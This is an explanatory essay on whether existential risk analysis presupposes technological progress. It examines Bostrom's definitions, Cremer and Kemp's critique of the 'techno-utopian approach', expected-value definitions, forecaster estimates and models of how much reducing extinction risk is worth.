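# Does existential risk analysis presuppose technological progress?

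## What does it mean to say that existential risk analysis presupposes progress?

Existential risk analysis is the study of events that could end humanity or permanently ruin its future. Researchers look at asteroid impacts, supervolcanic eruptions, nuclear war, climate change, engineered pathogens and advanced artificial intelligence, and try to work out how likely each is, how bad it would be and what could prevent it. Since the 19th century, novelists and scientists had worried about particular ways the world could end. Beard and Torres (2024), in *Ripples on the Great Sea of Life*, date the unified field to *Existential Risks*, a 2002 paper by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Bostrom grouped together very different threats that would either annihilate intelligent life originating on Earth or permanently and drastically curtail its potential.

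Critics say the field rests on a belief in progress. They say its researchers assume that technology advances by itself, that it ought to advance, and that a high-technology future gives history its point. If the critics are right, a person who rejects these assumptions may have no reason to accept the field's conclusions. But the strength of this criticism depends on what "rests on" means and on which of the assumptions the field's conclusions require.

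### Why the field looks to technology

The suspicion comes partly from the subject matter, since most of the risks on the list are technological. In the 2002 paper, Bostrom held that there were probably no significant existential risks before the mid-20th century, apart from comets and asteroids. He counted the first atomic explosion as the first man-made one, because there was some concern at the time that it might ignite the atmosphere. It could not have done so, but nobody could yet rule it out. *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013) attributed the great bulk of foreseeable risk to human activity, and most of the biggest risks to possible breakthroughs in biotechnology, molecular nanotechnology and machine intelligence.

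The argument for setting natural risks aside doesn't depend on any view about progress. It relies on how long humans have already survived. *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction* (Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall, 2019) assumes that natural extinction strikes at a constant yearly rate μ, so that the chance of surviving t years is e^(−μt). *Homo sapiens* has lasted at least 200,000 years. At a rate of 1 in 14,000 a year, the chance of lasting that long would be about one in a million, which almost rules out a rate that high. At 1 in 87,000 it would be one in ten, so the true rate is probably lower still. Survivorship could bias these bounds, since only a species that survived can make this estimate, but in the paper's simplest model of that bias they change by less than a factor of two. There is no similar bound for the risk from nuclear or biological weapons, which our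 ancestors never faced.

Baum (2022), in *Assessing Natural Global Catastrophic Risks*, thinks this proves less than it seems to, because the 200,000-year record belongs to populations radically unlike today's and tells us little about whether modern civilization would survive a huge eruption or a solar storm. Baum also works through a standard formula for events that have never happened, which puts their yearly probability at 1/(3n) after n years. This gives about 2 in a million for 200,000 years, and about 4 in a thousand for the 77 years between the first nuclear weapon and Baum's paper. The second estimate is more than a thousand times higher only because the record is shorter, and a short record is compatible with a large risk without being evidence of one.

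So people have to rely on judgement for human-made risks. Hadshar, writing with the Forecasting Research Institute, compares the philosopher Toby Ord's 2020 estimates with the median answers that "superforecasters" (people with strong records on short-range questions) gave in a 2022 tournament.

| Cause | Superforecasters: human extinction by 2100 | Ord: existential catastrophe by 2120 |
|---|---|---|
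| Artificial intelligence | 0.38% | 10% |
| Engineered pathogens | 0.01% | 3.3% |
| Nuclear war | 0.074% | 0.1% |
| Natural pathogens | 0.0018% | 0.01% |
| Non-anthropogenic events | 0.0043% | 0.01% |

Ord's category is wider than extinction, so the columns are not strictly comparable. The AI figures are also old, since the forecasters stopped updating their forecasts in October 2022. Natural causes still come last in both columns, though the estimates for engineered pathogens differ more than three-hundredfold. Technology dominates the list of extinction risks, but less so when the list covers enormous disasters that leave survivors. When asked about the death of a tenth of humanity within five years, the superforecasters put natural pathogens slightly ahead of engineered ones, at 1% against 0.8%.

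### Three waves of research

Beard and Torres divide the field's history up to 2020 into three waves, each with its own definitions, values and methods. They add that the waves are not social groups, that many scholars have moved between them, and that later waves did not replace earlier ones.

The transhumanist wave began with Bostrom's 2002 paper. Transhumanism is the view that it is good to use technology to move beyond present human biological limits, such as those on lifespan, intelligence or the capacity for happiness. Bostrom's early work combined it with total utilitarianism, the view that we should produce as much total well-being as possible, whether by improving existing lives or by adding happy ones. On the combined view, astronomical numbers of enhanced beings might live very well in the future, and anything that prevents that future looks like the worst possible loss.

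Beard and Torres point out that the technologies expected to deliver this future were also the ones most likely to kill everybody. In 2000, Bill Joy argued in *WIRED* that we should therefore limit the development of the most dangerous ones. Anyone who wanted the posthuman future could hardly accept that, and so needed a field of study devoted to developing these technologies safely. The field's early method was to sort risks by cause, trace the path from each cause to catastrophe, and look for a way to interrupt it.

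The longtermist wave grew out of effective altruism, a movement that took shape around 2009 and tries to find out how to do the most good with limited money and time. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) gives the usual short definition of longtermism, which is that making the distant future go better is among the most important moral tasks we have today. The strong version holds that effects on the far future usually matter most. Neither version depends on transhumanism. Both rest on the claims that future people count as much as present ones and that there could be vastly more of them. To compare ways of helping, longtermists rely on expected value, which is the sum of the values of the possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. A one-in-a-thousand chance of losing eight billion lives is an expected loss of eight million. Effective altruism also funded new research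 centres and much of the field's growth. In 2020 Beard and Torres thought that effective altruists with longtermist convictions made up a large portion of the field's scholars, perhaps a significant majority.

The later wave came from contact with disaster studies, environmental science and public policy. Its researchers are more interested in how societies become fragile than in finding the one hazard that could kill everyone. Hin-Yan Liu, Kristian Lauta and Matthijs Maas distinguish a hazard (a supervolcanic eruption) from a vulnerability (harvests that fail worldwide) and from the exposure that connects them (dimmed sunlight), and point out that a fairly small shock can bring down a society that is vulnerable enough. These researchers don't share a single ethical theory. Many reject the idea of maximising future value, and they write more about averting present dangers than about what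 humanity might become.

### The techno-utopian approach

Critics who complain about progress mostly have the transhumanist and longtermist waves in mind. In *Democratising Risk*, Cremer and Kemp (2024) criticise what they call the "techno-utopian approach", which they say is based on transhumanism, total utilitarianism and strong longtermism. By their account, its adherents believe that a maximally developed technological future could contain enormous value, that failing to realise this value would be an existential catastrophe, and that we have an overwhelming duty to prevent such a failure. Cremer and Kemp find the approach in Bostrom's papers of 2002, 2003 and 2013 and in nearly every popular book on the subject, including Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and Ord's *The Precipice*. They consider it the field's original approach and by far its most influential.

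They also call it an ideal type, meaning a composite picture that no single text has to match in every detail. They compare it to capitalism, which we can discuss in general even though national economies differ. An ideal type is a reasonable way to describe a school of thought but a poor way to settle what a particular argument assumes, because that argument may lack some features of the composite. Beard and Torres note, for example, that effective altruism had no prior commitment to transhumanism. Even after showing that the techno-utopian approach is built on progress, a reader still has to check whether a given paper on pandemics is too.

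All three pillars concern what is valuable or what we owe to whom. Cremer and Kemp also complain that the field seems committed to technological determinism, but they list this separately, among faults of method. This complaint is about forecasting, and a person could share every value in the three pillars and still think that we can choose which technologies to build.

### Four assumptions in one charge

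The charge that existential risk analysis presupposes progress can refer to four different assumptions. The *predictive* assumption is that technology will keep advancing. The *evaluative* assumption is that this advance is good. The *definitional* assumption is that the concept of existential risk refers to technological advance, so that nobody can explain the concept without mentioning it. The *historical* assumption is that history has a direction, with high technology as its destination or at least its next stage.

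People do hold some of these views without the others. Joy expected the new technologies to become very powerful and wanted to refuse some of them, so he predicted their advance without approving of it. A transhumanist who fears that humanity will stall permanently approves of the advance but doubts that it will continue. Someone who sees history as a long slide into domination by machines believes history has a direction but hates where it leads.

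In the field's writing, the four tend to appear together. The abstract of Bostrom's 2002 paper begins with "accelerating technological progress" and describes humankind as approaching "a critical phase in its career". This is a forecast, but it also treats humankind as having a career. 80,000 Hours' *The case for reducing existential risks*, an introduction from inside the effective altruism movement, has a heading that begins "A history of progress" and ends with the most dangerous epoch in human history. The text under the heading is mostly economic history. It says that nearly everyone was poor for millennia, until the Industrial Revolution, and that the growth that followed created the conditions for human-made threats to survival. Removing the word "progress" there would not change the factual claim.

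### Presupposition, premise and association

A claim presupposes something if it fails without it, whereas a claim can survive the loss of a supporting reason. Rumfitt (1998), in *Presupposition*, illustrates the strict sense with "Kepler died in misery", which presupposes that Kepler existed. If he did not, the sentence is neither true nor false. Practical claims can fail in a looser sense, by losing their point. Someone who sees no good in becoming posthuman can understand advice on how to protect humanity's chance of becoming posthuman, but has no reason to follow it. Both kinds of failure count as presupposition here.

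A claim depends less on a premise than on a presupposition. If we lose one of several reasons for expecting a flood, the flood warning still makes sense but has less support.

Mere association gives even less reason to think that existential risk analysis presupposes progress. Transhumanists founded the field, but *Genetic Fallacy* (2018) describes the error of drawing a conclusion solely from where an idea came from. The Blog of the APA's *why the genetic fallacy is not a fallacy* (2021) uses the smoking ban in Nazi Germany as its example. The ban's history is irrelevant to whether smoking is harmful, because overwhelming independent evidence shows that it is. Likewise, Bostrom's hopes for posthumanity have no bearing on how often asteroids hit the Earth.

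Critics sometimes stretch the association. *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (2025) treats the investor Marc Andreessen's case for faster AI development as a longtermist obligation. But the words it quotes are about deaths that AI could prevent in car crashes, pandemics and wartime friendly fire. One can accept or reject that argument without holding any view about the far future.

Origins matter more where independent evidence is thin, as it is in much of this field. In the 2022 tournament, the seven biorisk specialists who answered put the chance of extinction from pathogens by 2100 at about 1%, and the superforecasters put it at 0.012%. Williams, also writing with the Forecasting Research Institute, reports that the organisers had recruited some of their experts through groups working on existential risk, and suspected that these experts were more worried than the wider profession.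 *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that in disagreements of this sort, neither specialists nor generalists had materially changed the other side's views after four months of discussion. When an estimate rests on judgement alone, knowing whose judgement it is gives a reason to treat it with caution, but cannot show that it is wrong.

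### The removal test

One can test which of these relations holds in a given case by removing only the assumption and seeing which conclusions still follow. If a conclusion becomes meaningless or pointless, it presupposed the assumption. If it still follows, but with a lower probability or smaller stakes, the assumption was a premise. If nothing changes, the conclusion and the assumption were only associated.

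The test has to be applied to each conclusion separately. *Non-Catastrophic Presupposition Failure* discusses a puzzle that the philosopher P. F. Strawson noticed. "The King of France is bald" seems impossible to judge true or false, since there is no such king, yet "The King of France is behind that door" seems simply false. A failed presupposition can make one sentence impossible to judge but not another, so a flaw in the field's definition of existential risk need not undermine everything written about existential risk. Removing assumptions one at a time is also not enough. Extinction might matter because of the people it would kill or because of the generations it would prevent. The concern remains if either reason is removed, which could make both seem unnecessary when at least one is needed.

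Someone who thinks biotechnology should never have advanced can still share Bostrom's concern about engineered pathogens. His 2002 paper describes Australian researchers who were trying to make a contraceptive virus for pest control and accidentally produced a mousepox virus that killed every unvaccinated mouse and half the vaccinated ones. Bostrom fears that someone could do something similar with a human disease. This concern assumes that such a virus is possible to make and that the deaths it caused would be bad, but not that the research was worth doing, that history has a direction, or that humanity has a further stage of development to reach.

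The predictive assumption is harder to remove. The mousepox accident has already happened, so part of the danger can be established without a forecast, but estimating its size requires one. Williams reports that most teams in the tournament expected technology to put dangerous pathogens within reach of more people, and most forecasters also expected it to supply better ways of fighting disease. If biotechnology stopped advancing, both trends would stop and the estimate would have to change, so continued advance is a premise of the estimate. Forecasters can sometimes isolate this premise by asking a conditional question, as a follow-up survey to the tournament did for AI. Among the superforecasters who replied, the median estimate of the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 was 0.225%. It rose to 1% if AI able to replace human labour cheaply and completely arrives by 2070, an estimate that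 requires no prediction about whether such AI will arrive.

Bostrom concludes his discussion of pathogens by suggesting that nanomedicine may eventually end the worry about biological weapons. That hope does depend on further technological progress, and opponents of biotechnology, who would rather close the laboratories, have no reason to share it.

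## Do the definitions of existential risk assume technological progress?

Bostrom defined existential risk in 2002 and again in 2013, and most later writers start from one of these definitions. Neither contains the word "technology", but technology does come up in his lists of the outcomes that count as existential catastrophes.

### Bangs, crunches, shrieks and whimpers

In 2002 Bostrom began by sorting risks by scope and intensity. The theft of a car is personal and endurable, a genocide is local and terminal, and existential risks are global and terminal. An outcome that kills no one can still be terminal if it permanently cripples people's chances of living the sort of life they aspire to. These initial definitions don't mention technology. Someone who wants only to farm and raise children can suffer a terminal loss, and if becoming posthuman turns out to be impossible, people who never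 wanted it lose nothing.

Bostrom's four classes of existential risk are more specific. A "bang" is a fairly sudden disaster, accidental or deliberate, that wipes out intelligent life originating on Earth. In a "crunch", human life goes on but humankind can never develop into posthumanity, which Bostrom defines as a society of technologically enhanced beings with far greater abilities and far longer lives than ours. In a "shriek", humanity reaches some form of posthumanity, but it is an extremely narrow band of what was possible and desirable. In a "whimper", a posthuman civilization gradually and irrevocably loses almost everything we value.

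Three of the four classes, all except bangs, therefore refer to a high-technology future. Bostrom finds only one assumption hidden in the definition of a bang, which is that being alive is not worse than not existing. An asteroid that killed everyone would be a bang even for people who find posthumanity repellent.

Technology matters most in crunches. Some of Bostrom's examples would be miserable to live through, such as a collapse from which nobody can rebuild because earlier generations have used up the easily mined coal and oil. Others need not be, such as a religious or ecological movement taking over the world and stopping technological development for good. Another example is "technological arrest", in which becoming posthuman is too difficult for anyone to achieve. Bostrom counts this as an existential disaster even though nobody does anything wrong and life gets no worse.

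The class of crunches assumes a future state that humanity can fail to reach, but it doesn't include a forecast that technology will advance. If anything, it requires that progress can stop, and Bostrom warns that progress may be less inevitable than it looks.

### Why the chances without technology are "nil"

Bostrom's 2002 paper also argues that we should not blame technology for creating large existential risks. He writes that our chances of avoiding existential risks would be "nil" without technology, whereas we have some chance with it. Out of context, this sounds like a finding about how long low-technology societies survive.

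Under Bostrom's definition, a society that never develops advanced technology has no chance of avoiding existential disaster, however few asteroids hit it. Such a society has suffered technological arrest, which counts as a crunch, and a crunch is a kind of existential disaster. Because this conclusion is true by definition, we learn nothing from it about how well the society would survive other hazards.

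If only extinction counts as an existential catastrophe, the remark becomes a factual claim that needs evidence. Over a century or two it would be false, because humans survived for 200,000 years with very little technology. Over a billion years it might be true, but showing that would take an argument about natural hazards, not just a definition. The remark is also a poor defence of technology, because someone who fears that new weapons will kill everyone won't be reassured to hear that a quiet future without them would also be classed as an existential catastrophe.

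### Technological maturity

In the 2013 paper, Bostrom defined the classes by "technological maturity" instead of posthumanity. A civilization is technologically mature when its capabilities give it close to the highest feasible economic productivity and control over nature. The new main definition covers threats of premature extinction and of the "permanent and drastic destruction" of the potential of Earth-originating intelligent life "for desirable future development". The four classes under this definition all mention technological maturity.

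| Class | What happens | Where maturity comes in |
|---|---|---|
| Human extinction | Humanity dies out prematurely | "Prematurely" means before maturity |
| Permanent stagnation | Humanity survives | It never reaches maturity |
| Flawed realization | Humanity's future goes badly and nobody can put it right | The flaw lies in how humanity reaches maturity |
| Subsequent ruination | Humanity permanently loses good prospects | The loss comes after maturity |

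"Humanity" here means all intelligent life that originates on Earth, so our evolved or artificial successors could count.

The definition of extinction depends much less on technological maturity than the definition of permanent stagnation does. Humanity will end eventually, so Bostrom needs a way to distinguish premature extinction from the rest. He calls it an existential success if humanity realizes a reasonably large part of its potential before the heat death of the universe ends it. For most purposes, another cut-off would work just as well. If extinction counted as premature whenever it happened while the Earth was still habitable, extinction in 2100 would still qualify. But without maturity, the definition of permanent stagnation is reduced to "humanity survives", which is not a catastrophe. Permanent stagnation, unlike extinction, therefore presupposes a high-technology destination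 in the strict sense.

Bostrom divides stagnation into unrecovered collapse, an endless cycle of collapse and recovery, and plateauing. People living through a collapse would have reasons to object to it whatever they thought of progress. In a plateau, technology levels off, perhaps somewhat above where it is now, and stays far below technological maturity. Bostrom thinks the rapid change of modern times makes a plateau seem less imminent, though a stable global regime might cause one by blocking further change.

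Bostrom explains in a note that a technologically mature civilization only has to be able to develop and deploy its possible technologies easily and quickly if it decides to. A civilization that could send self-replicating probes to other stars but prefers to stay at home is therefore mature. Critics sometimes take maturity to require more. Cremer and Kemp write that under Bostrom's typology a failure to spread beyond Earth is an existential risk, and that anything short of fully exploiting the available matter counts as failure.

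It could still be on the list, because flawed realization includes cases where humanity has mature technology but achieves only a small fraction of the value it could have. Whether staying at home is such a case depends on whether a future is better when humanity settles more planets, so Cremer and Kemp's reading needs a theory of value in addition to the definition. Their complaint does hold for capability itself, because a society that decides it has enough technology, and would need centuries of research to build such probes, does not count as mature, however good its reasons for stopping.

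### Is stagnation bad by definition?

Bostrom says that "purely descriptive criteria" specify extinction and permanent stagnation, while flawed realization and subsequent ruination involve value judgements. He also says it is "on no account a conceptual truth" that existential catastrophes are bad. That claim is hard to reconcile with his main definition, which refers to *desirable* development, and with his remark in the same paper that a risk is a prospect we evaluate negatively.

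Some of the awkwardness is only apparent, because an event can destroy desirable potential and still be for the best overall. Bostrom denies that it is a conceptual truth that existential catastrophes are bad overall, since one might prevent a worse one. Suppose extinction saved humanity from endless torture under a regime that was certain to take power. The extinction would destroy whatever chance of a good future there was, but it might still be the better outcome.

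The claim that stagnation is purely descriptive is harder to reconcile with the headline definition. Suppose that no technologically mature future would be desirable, perhaps because near-total control over nature would empty human life of meaning, and that technology levels off for good. Humanity never reaches technological maturity, so this is permanent stagnation. Yet humanity has lost no potential for desirable development, since nothing desirable lay beyond that level of technology. This future is therefore an existential catastrophe according to the list but not the headline definition.

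The two agree only on the further assumption that a mature civilization could be extremely good. Bostrom argues that it could, because mature technology would let it reach far more of the universe's resources, use them more efficiently, and could support astronomical numbers of long and fulfilling lives. He also has an argument that doesn't depend on any picture of the good future, so someone with no interest in digital minds could accept it. We may be badly confused about what is valuable, so we should want our descendants to be wiser and better coordinated than we are, with uncorrupted values and enough power to act on what they learn.

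Both arguments rely on the evaluative assumption about progress, though in a weak form. Bostrom says explicitly that more technology may harm a civilization that lacks the insight and coordination to handle it. He only needs to claim that great capability, if reached safely, could be put to very good use. This is still a claim about value, and someone could understand all of his terms and deny it.

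Bostrom's chart of risks has a similar problem. He places existential risks where the damage is "crushing", meaning death or a permanent and drastic reduction in quality of life, and says all four classes belong there. But a comfortable plateau reduces nobody's quality of life below today's. It counts as crushing only if we compare it with the lives people might have had in a more technologically advanced civilization.

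### Potential and expected value

Later definitions leave out technological maturity. Ord (2020), in *The precipice*, defines an existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's longterm potential. Convergence Analysis' *Are existential risks just about humanity* quotes Ord's explanation that the definition is not meant to exclude animals, the environment or the successors of *Homo sapiens*. For Ord, losing our potential means getting locked into a bad set of futures. This can happen through extinction, an unrecoverable collapse of civilization, or an unrecoverable dystopia, in which civilization survives in a terrible form with little or no value. Ord does not list technological stagnation separately.

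Cotton-Barratt and Ord (2015), in *Existential Risk and Existential Hope*, had already tried to define existential catastrophe without the idea of potential. They imagine a totalitarian regime that rules the Earth for thousands of years, with no possibility of escape, until a supervolcano kills everyone. If only extinction counts, the catastrophe is the eruption, although most of the damage was done when the regime took over. Bostrom's definition correctly counts the takeover as the catastrophe. But it runs into trouble if there is a slight chance of escape. If we call the takeover an existential catastrophe and people do escape, the loss was not permanent, but if we don't call it one, we leave out the kind of event we should be trying to prevent. Cotton-Barratt and Ord therefore propose defining an existential catastrophe as an event that causes the loss of a large fraction of expected value,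 where "value" is whatever we care about.

In *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, Greaves (2023) compares these approaches and ends up with a definition close to Cotton-Barratt and Ord's. If existential catastrophe is defined by the value an event actually destroys, then helping someone across the road would be a catastrophe if it changed who was later born and so led to a global tyranny a century from now, which seems strange. A definition based on expected value avoids this because nobody could have foreseen the connection.

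Greaves also considers several meanings of "potential" and concludes that the sensible one is expected value, which makes the two kinds of definition equivalent. If potential meant the value of the best future still possible, humanity would lose none under a tyranny with a 1% chance of overthrow, because the best future would still be possible. Another reading is how well things would go, on average, if humanity followed the best possible course. This reading leaves tyrannies out of the calculation, although they are among the outcomes people worry about most.

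Greaves's preferred version can be put in a formula. Let E be the expected value of the future as things stand, E(C) its expected value if event C happens, and E(X) its expected value if humanity goes extinct at once and painlessly. Then C is an existential catastrophe if

E − E(C) > α × (E − E(X)),

where α is a large fraction such as 50% or 90%. In words, the event has to be nearly as bad as extinction. Greaves computes E(C) by asking what C would cause, and ignores what it would merely reveal. If people living under a tyranny discover that it is permanent, the discovery is terrible news, but the catastrophe happened when the tyranny became permanent.

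The formula doesn't mention technology, so whether a plateau counts depends on the values and probabilities we put into it. Suppose extinction is worth 0, a good plateau is worth 1, and humanity has a 50% chance of reaching maturity and a 50% chance of plateauing anyway.

- If a mature future is worth 2, the expected value is 1.5. An event that makes the plateau certain costs 0.5, or a third of the total, which is too little for an existential catastrophe at either value of α.
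- If a mature future is worth 1,000, the expected value is 500.5 and the same event costs 499.5. That is 99.8% of the total, so it is an existential catastrophe.
- If a mature future is worth 2 but the attempt to reach it has a 60% chance of causing extinction and a 40% chance of success, the expected value is 0.8. Making the plateau certain is now an improvement.

Some readers are happy with the middle result. A comment in an online discussion of *Existential Risk and Existential Hope* points out that a small chance of colonising the galaxy can account for much of the expected value, and that people normally want to count getting stuck without further progress as an existential catastrophe, even if billions of people would live good lives. Another complaint in the discussion is that the definition depends entirely on the opaque word "value". This fits the way these definitions have changed,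 since they no longer mention progress explicitly but still depend on how much value it is given.

Under an expected-value definition, it also matters how a plateau comes about. Cotton-Barratt and Ord observe that Bostrom measures us against the most optimistic future we could reach, so that missing an enormous gain counts as a catastrophe. They find it more natural to call such gains "existential eucatastrophes", and give the origin of life as an example. If life never arises on a planet, the planet has missed a eucatastrophe, but it would be odd to say it has undergone a catastrophe lasting billions of years. Greaves applies the point to space, where founding the first self-sufficient settlement on another planet is an event but never founding one is not. An event that made settlement much less likely could still be a catastrophe. On this view, a regime that permanently suppresses research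 might cause an existential catastrophe, while a society in which each generation freely decides against further research might never undergo one.

### A billion years at today's technology

Cremer and Kemp test the definitions by imagining that humans live sustainably and equitably for the next billion years without major technological progress. They point out that Bostrom's definition puts this future in the same category as extinction in a nuclear war. The example was already in the 2021 version of their paper.

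The table compares three futures. In one, all intelligent life from Earth dies out in 2100. In another, a worldwide tyranny makes nearly everyone miserable, and nobody can ever overthrow it. In the third, a just and stable society lasts a billion years at about today's level of technology and never gets beyond it.

| Definition | Extinction in 2100 | Permanent tyranny | Just plateau |
|---|---|---|---|
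| Extinction only | Yes | No | No |
| Bostrom, 2002 | Yes, a bang if sudden | Yes, a crunch or a shriek | Yes, a crunch |
| Bostrom, 2013 | Yes, human extinction | Yes, permanent stagnation or flawed realization | Yes, permanent stagnation |
| Ord: loss of potential | Yes | Yes, an unrecoverable dystopia | Depends on what our potential includes |
| Cotton-Barratt and Ord, Greaves: loss of expected value | Yes, if the future was worth having | Yes, if the future was worth having | Depends on the value and probability of the futures lost |

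Only Bostrom's definitions count the just plateau as an existential catastrophe without further information. Under Ord's definition, one could argue either way, since a billion years of justice is not a terrible form of civilization but might be a small part of what humanity could have achieved.

Cremer and Kemp also say that many people would find it unintuitive to treat extinction and the plateau as morally equivalent. Putting both in one category doesn't make them equivalent. However, Bostrom says that the other classes are "of comparable seriousness" to extinction, because they could involve similarly enormous losses of expected value. That judgement depends on how large and how good the lost future would have been. By his cautious estimate, a billion people living on Earth for a billion years would amount to 10^16 lives. Extinction would prevent all of those lives, whereas the plateau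 would include them.

The plateau also has to end, because the brightening sun will make the Earth uninhabitable and its people will die unless they can leave. Someone who counts only extinction as a catastrophe can count that ending, but has no reason to count the billion years before it.

### Reaching safety before deciding what our potential is

Ord hopes to avoid disputes of this kind by postponing them. *The Precipice* sets out a three-phase strategy, which *What is existential security* reproduces at length. Humanity should first reach existential security, where existential risk is low and stays low. It should then undertake the Long Reflection, a patient collective discussion of what kind of future would be best. Humanity should start working to achieve its potential only after that discussion.

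Humanity is not secure if existential risk is low but never falls. If the risk stayed at 1% per century, humanity would last another 100 centuries on average. If it instead started at 1% and fell by a tenth every century, to 0.9%, then 0.81% and so on, the chance of never suffering an existential catastrophe would be just over 90%.

Cremer and Kemp think the plan is circular. To know which risks threaten our potential, we need to know what our potential is, and we are supposed to work that out during the Long Reflection. But the Long Reflection can't start until we have reached existential security, and we can't tell whether we have reached it unless we know which risks to count.

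The best reply is that we can recognise some threats to our potential without knowing exactly what that potential is. A student who hasn't chosen a career still has good reason to avoid a serious brain injury, because it would rule out most of the careers she might choose. Cremer and Kemp concede much of this, accepting that almost nobody would want to live in a nuclear winter, that an asteroid strike could remove many plausibly good options, and that most people would probably agree on avoiding extinction. That is enough for Ord's plan to get started, so the plan isn't entirely circular.

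The reply gets weaker as the outcomes become more contentious. We can't keep every option open, since nobody wants to preserve the option of a permanent tyranny, and deciding which futures are tyrannies requires some view about value. Options can also conflict. Cremer and Kemp note that slower technological progress is a risk to a transhumanist, while faster progress may be a risk to someone else.

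They also doubt that Ord's definition is as neutral as it looks. They complain that the last chapter of *The Precipice* dwells admiringly on transhumanism and expansion into space, and that Ord never explains why permanently losing agriculture would destroy our potential. They say that people who care most about virtue, freedom or equality need not find a long future without industry abhorrent. Bostrom is at least open about his transhumanist values, so readers who reject his view can easily see what they are rejecting.

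The point about agriculture is less convincing than the one about space. Before modern medicine, parents commonly buried several of their children, and someone can want to prevent a permanent return to that without caring about other planets. Ord opens the book hoping both for an end to disease, poverty and injustice on Earth and for trillions of years among billions of worlds. A permanent collapse would rule out both, while the just plateau would rule out the future in space but might still bring much of the improvement on Earth.

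Cremer and Kemp's last objection is that the definitions are too vague for a replicable risk assessment. The definitions don't specify how much potential humanity must lose, or how certain it must be that the loss is permanent. Greaves accepts some vagueness in α, on the grounds that the concept itself is vague. That is reasonable for a philosophical definition, but it causes problems when people use the definition to estimate probabilities. Ord puts the chance of existential catastrophe over the next century at one in six, and according to Cremer and Kemp, the media have repeatedly reported this as the chance of human extinction.

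## Does the importance of existential risk depend on a high-technology future?

People who agree on what an existential catastrophe is can still disagree about how much effort to spend on preventing one. Many existential risk researchers rank prevention above nearly every other cause because so many people might live after us. Cremer and Kemp object that the calculations behind this ranking often rely on continued technological development, happy future people and space settlements. If the ranking always depended on such a future, anyone who didn't expect or want that future could ignore the ranking.

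### Lives on Earth and lives in space

Bostrom's cautious estimate of 10^16 future lives assumes only that Earth supports a billion people at a time for a billion years. His much larger estimate of at least 10^54 years of experience, or 10^52 lives of ordinary length, assumes that our descendants settle the parts of the universe they can reach and that most of them are minds running on computers.

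Suppose we could lower the risk of extinction by one millionth of one percentage point, which is a change of 10^−8 in probability. On the cautious estimate this is worth

10^−8 × 10^16 = 10^8 lives.

That is a hundred times as much as saving a million people for certain. So the ranking can hold even if nobody ever leaves the planet and no mind ever runs on a computer. It doesn't require life to get better either, although Bostrom thinks technological and moral progress could make future lives considerably better than ours.

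The larger estimate makes a difference when the change in risk is extremely small. To do as much expected good as saving a million people, we would have to lower the risk by 10^−10 on the cautious estimate, but by only 10^−46 on the larger one. A serious programme to prevent nuclear war might plausibly achieve the first reduction, but almost any action could achieve the second, including one whose effects nobody could hope to measure. In Bostrom's example, the larger estimate has only a 1% chance of being right and we lower the risk by 10^−20. He values this at 10^20 lives, but his figures give 10^30. It is a little worrying that an error by a factor of ten billion makes no difference to the conclusion.

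From these numbers Bostrom derives a rule of thumb called "maxipok", which is to maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning one without an existential catastrophe. He intends it for people who want to help humanity as a whole, and accepts that there are other moral goals. But the cautious estimate supports only part of this rule, because maxipok also tells us to prevent a permanent plateau, and all 10^16 lives in that estimate could still be lived on a plateau. To give preventing a plateau the same priority as preventing extinction, we need something like the larger estimate, or a belief that life beyond the plateau would have been far better.

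### What the cautious estimate takes for granted

Bostrom explicitly assumes, as a simplification, that lives usually have positive value and that two similar lives are worth twice as much as one. He also assumes that a life's value does not depend on when it takes place or whether the person already exists.

People can reject any of these assumptions without having a view on technology. Knutzen (2023), in *Unfinished Business*, mentions the philosopher John Broome's "intuition of neutrality", that adding happy people to the world makes it neither better nor worse. For someone with this intuition, the loss of 10^16 future lives doesn't make extinction any worse. Others would discount the future. If a benefit counts for 1% less for each year it is delayed, a life a thousand years from now counts for less than 1/20,000 of a life today, and most of the billion years hardly matter.

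The estimate also depends on the factual assumption that humanity will last for the full billion years if it survives the present danger.

### If the danger never passes

The philosopher David Thorstad attacks this assumption in *High risk, low reward*, starting from a simple model that Ord had used. Each century of human existence has the same value, v, and each century carries the same risk of extinction, r. We get a century's value only if we survive it, so the expected value of the future is

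v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)² + v(1 − r)³ + … = v(1 − r)/r.

If r is one in six, Ord's figure for the coming century, the future is worth only 5v, the value of five centuries, however long the Earth remains habitable.

Now suppose we remove a fraction f of this century's risk and leave the later risk alone. Our chance of surviving the century rises by f × r. If we do survive, we get the value of this century and of the future after it, which together come to v/r. The gain is therefore

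(f × r) × (v/r) = f × v.

The risk r cancels out because a higher r means more risk to remove but a shorter future to protect, and the two effects balance exactly. Halving a 20% risk is therefore worth the same as halving a 2% risk. Removing all of this century's risk (f = 1) raises the value of the future from 5v to 6v, a gain of only one century's value.

We can apply the same model to Bostrom's calculation. The table assumes a billion lives per century and shows the value of lowering this century's risk by 10^−8 at different levels of risk in later centuries.

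| Risk in each later century | Expected length of the future if we survive this century | Lives in that future | Value of lowering this century's risk by 10^−8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None for a billion years | 1 billion years | 10^16 | 100 million lives |
| 0.01% | 1 million years | 10^13 | 100,000 lives |
| 1% | 10,000 years | 10^11 | 1,000 lives |
| One in six | 600 years | 6 × 10^9 | 60 lives |

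Ord estimates the total natural existential risk over the next century at 0.01%. At that rate, humanity could expect to last about a million years if it eliminated every risk of its own making but did nothing about asteroids and volcanoes. Preventing extinction would still be very valuable, but Bostrom's tiny reduction in risk would no longer be worth more than saving a million people. Lasting a billion years would require reducing natural risks too, so the Earth-only estimate may depend on better technology, though not on space settlement or digital minds.

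A high-technology future could also help the argument by making later centuries more valuable than this one. At one of the growth rates Thorstad considers, the value of a century grows with the cube of the number of centuries elapsed, as it might if humanity spread through space in every direction at a steady speed. Removing a tenth of a constant 20% risk per century is then worth about 60v, which is much more than the 0.1v without growth but not astronomical. If the risk is only 0.02% per century, removing a tenth of it is worth 75 billion v. A galactic future adds relatively little to the value of survival if humanity will probably die out long before reaching it.

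The best escape for someone who thinks the risk is high is the *time of perils* hypothesis, usually credited to the astronomer Carl Sagan. It holds that existential risk is high now but will fall to a very low level if humanity survives this period. Suppose the risk is one in six this century and 0.01% in every century after it. Removing all of this century's risk then gains

(1/6) × v/0.0001 ≈ 1,667v,

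instead of v. Nothing has changed except the later risk.

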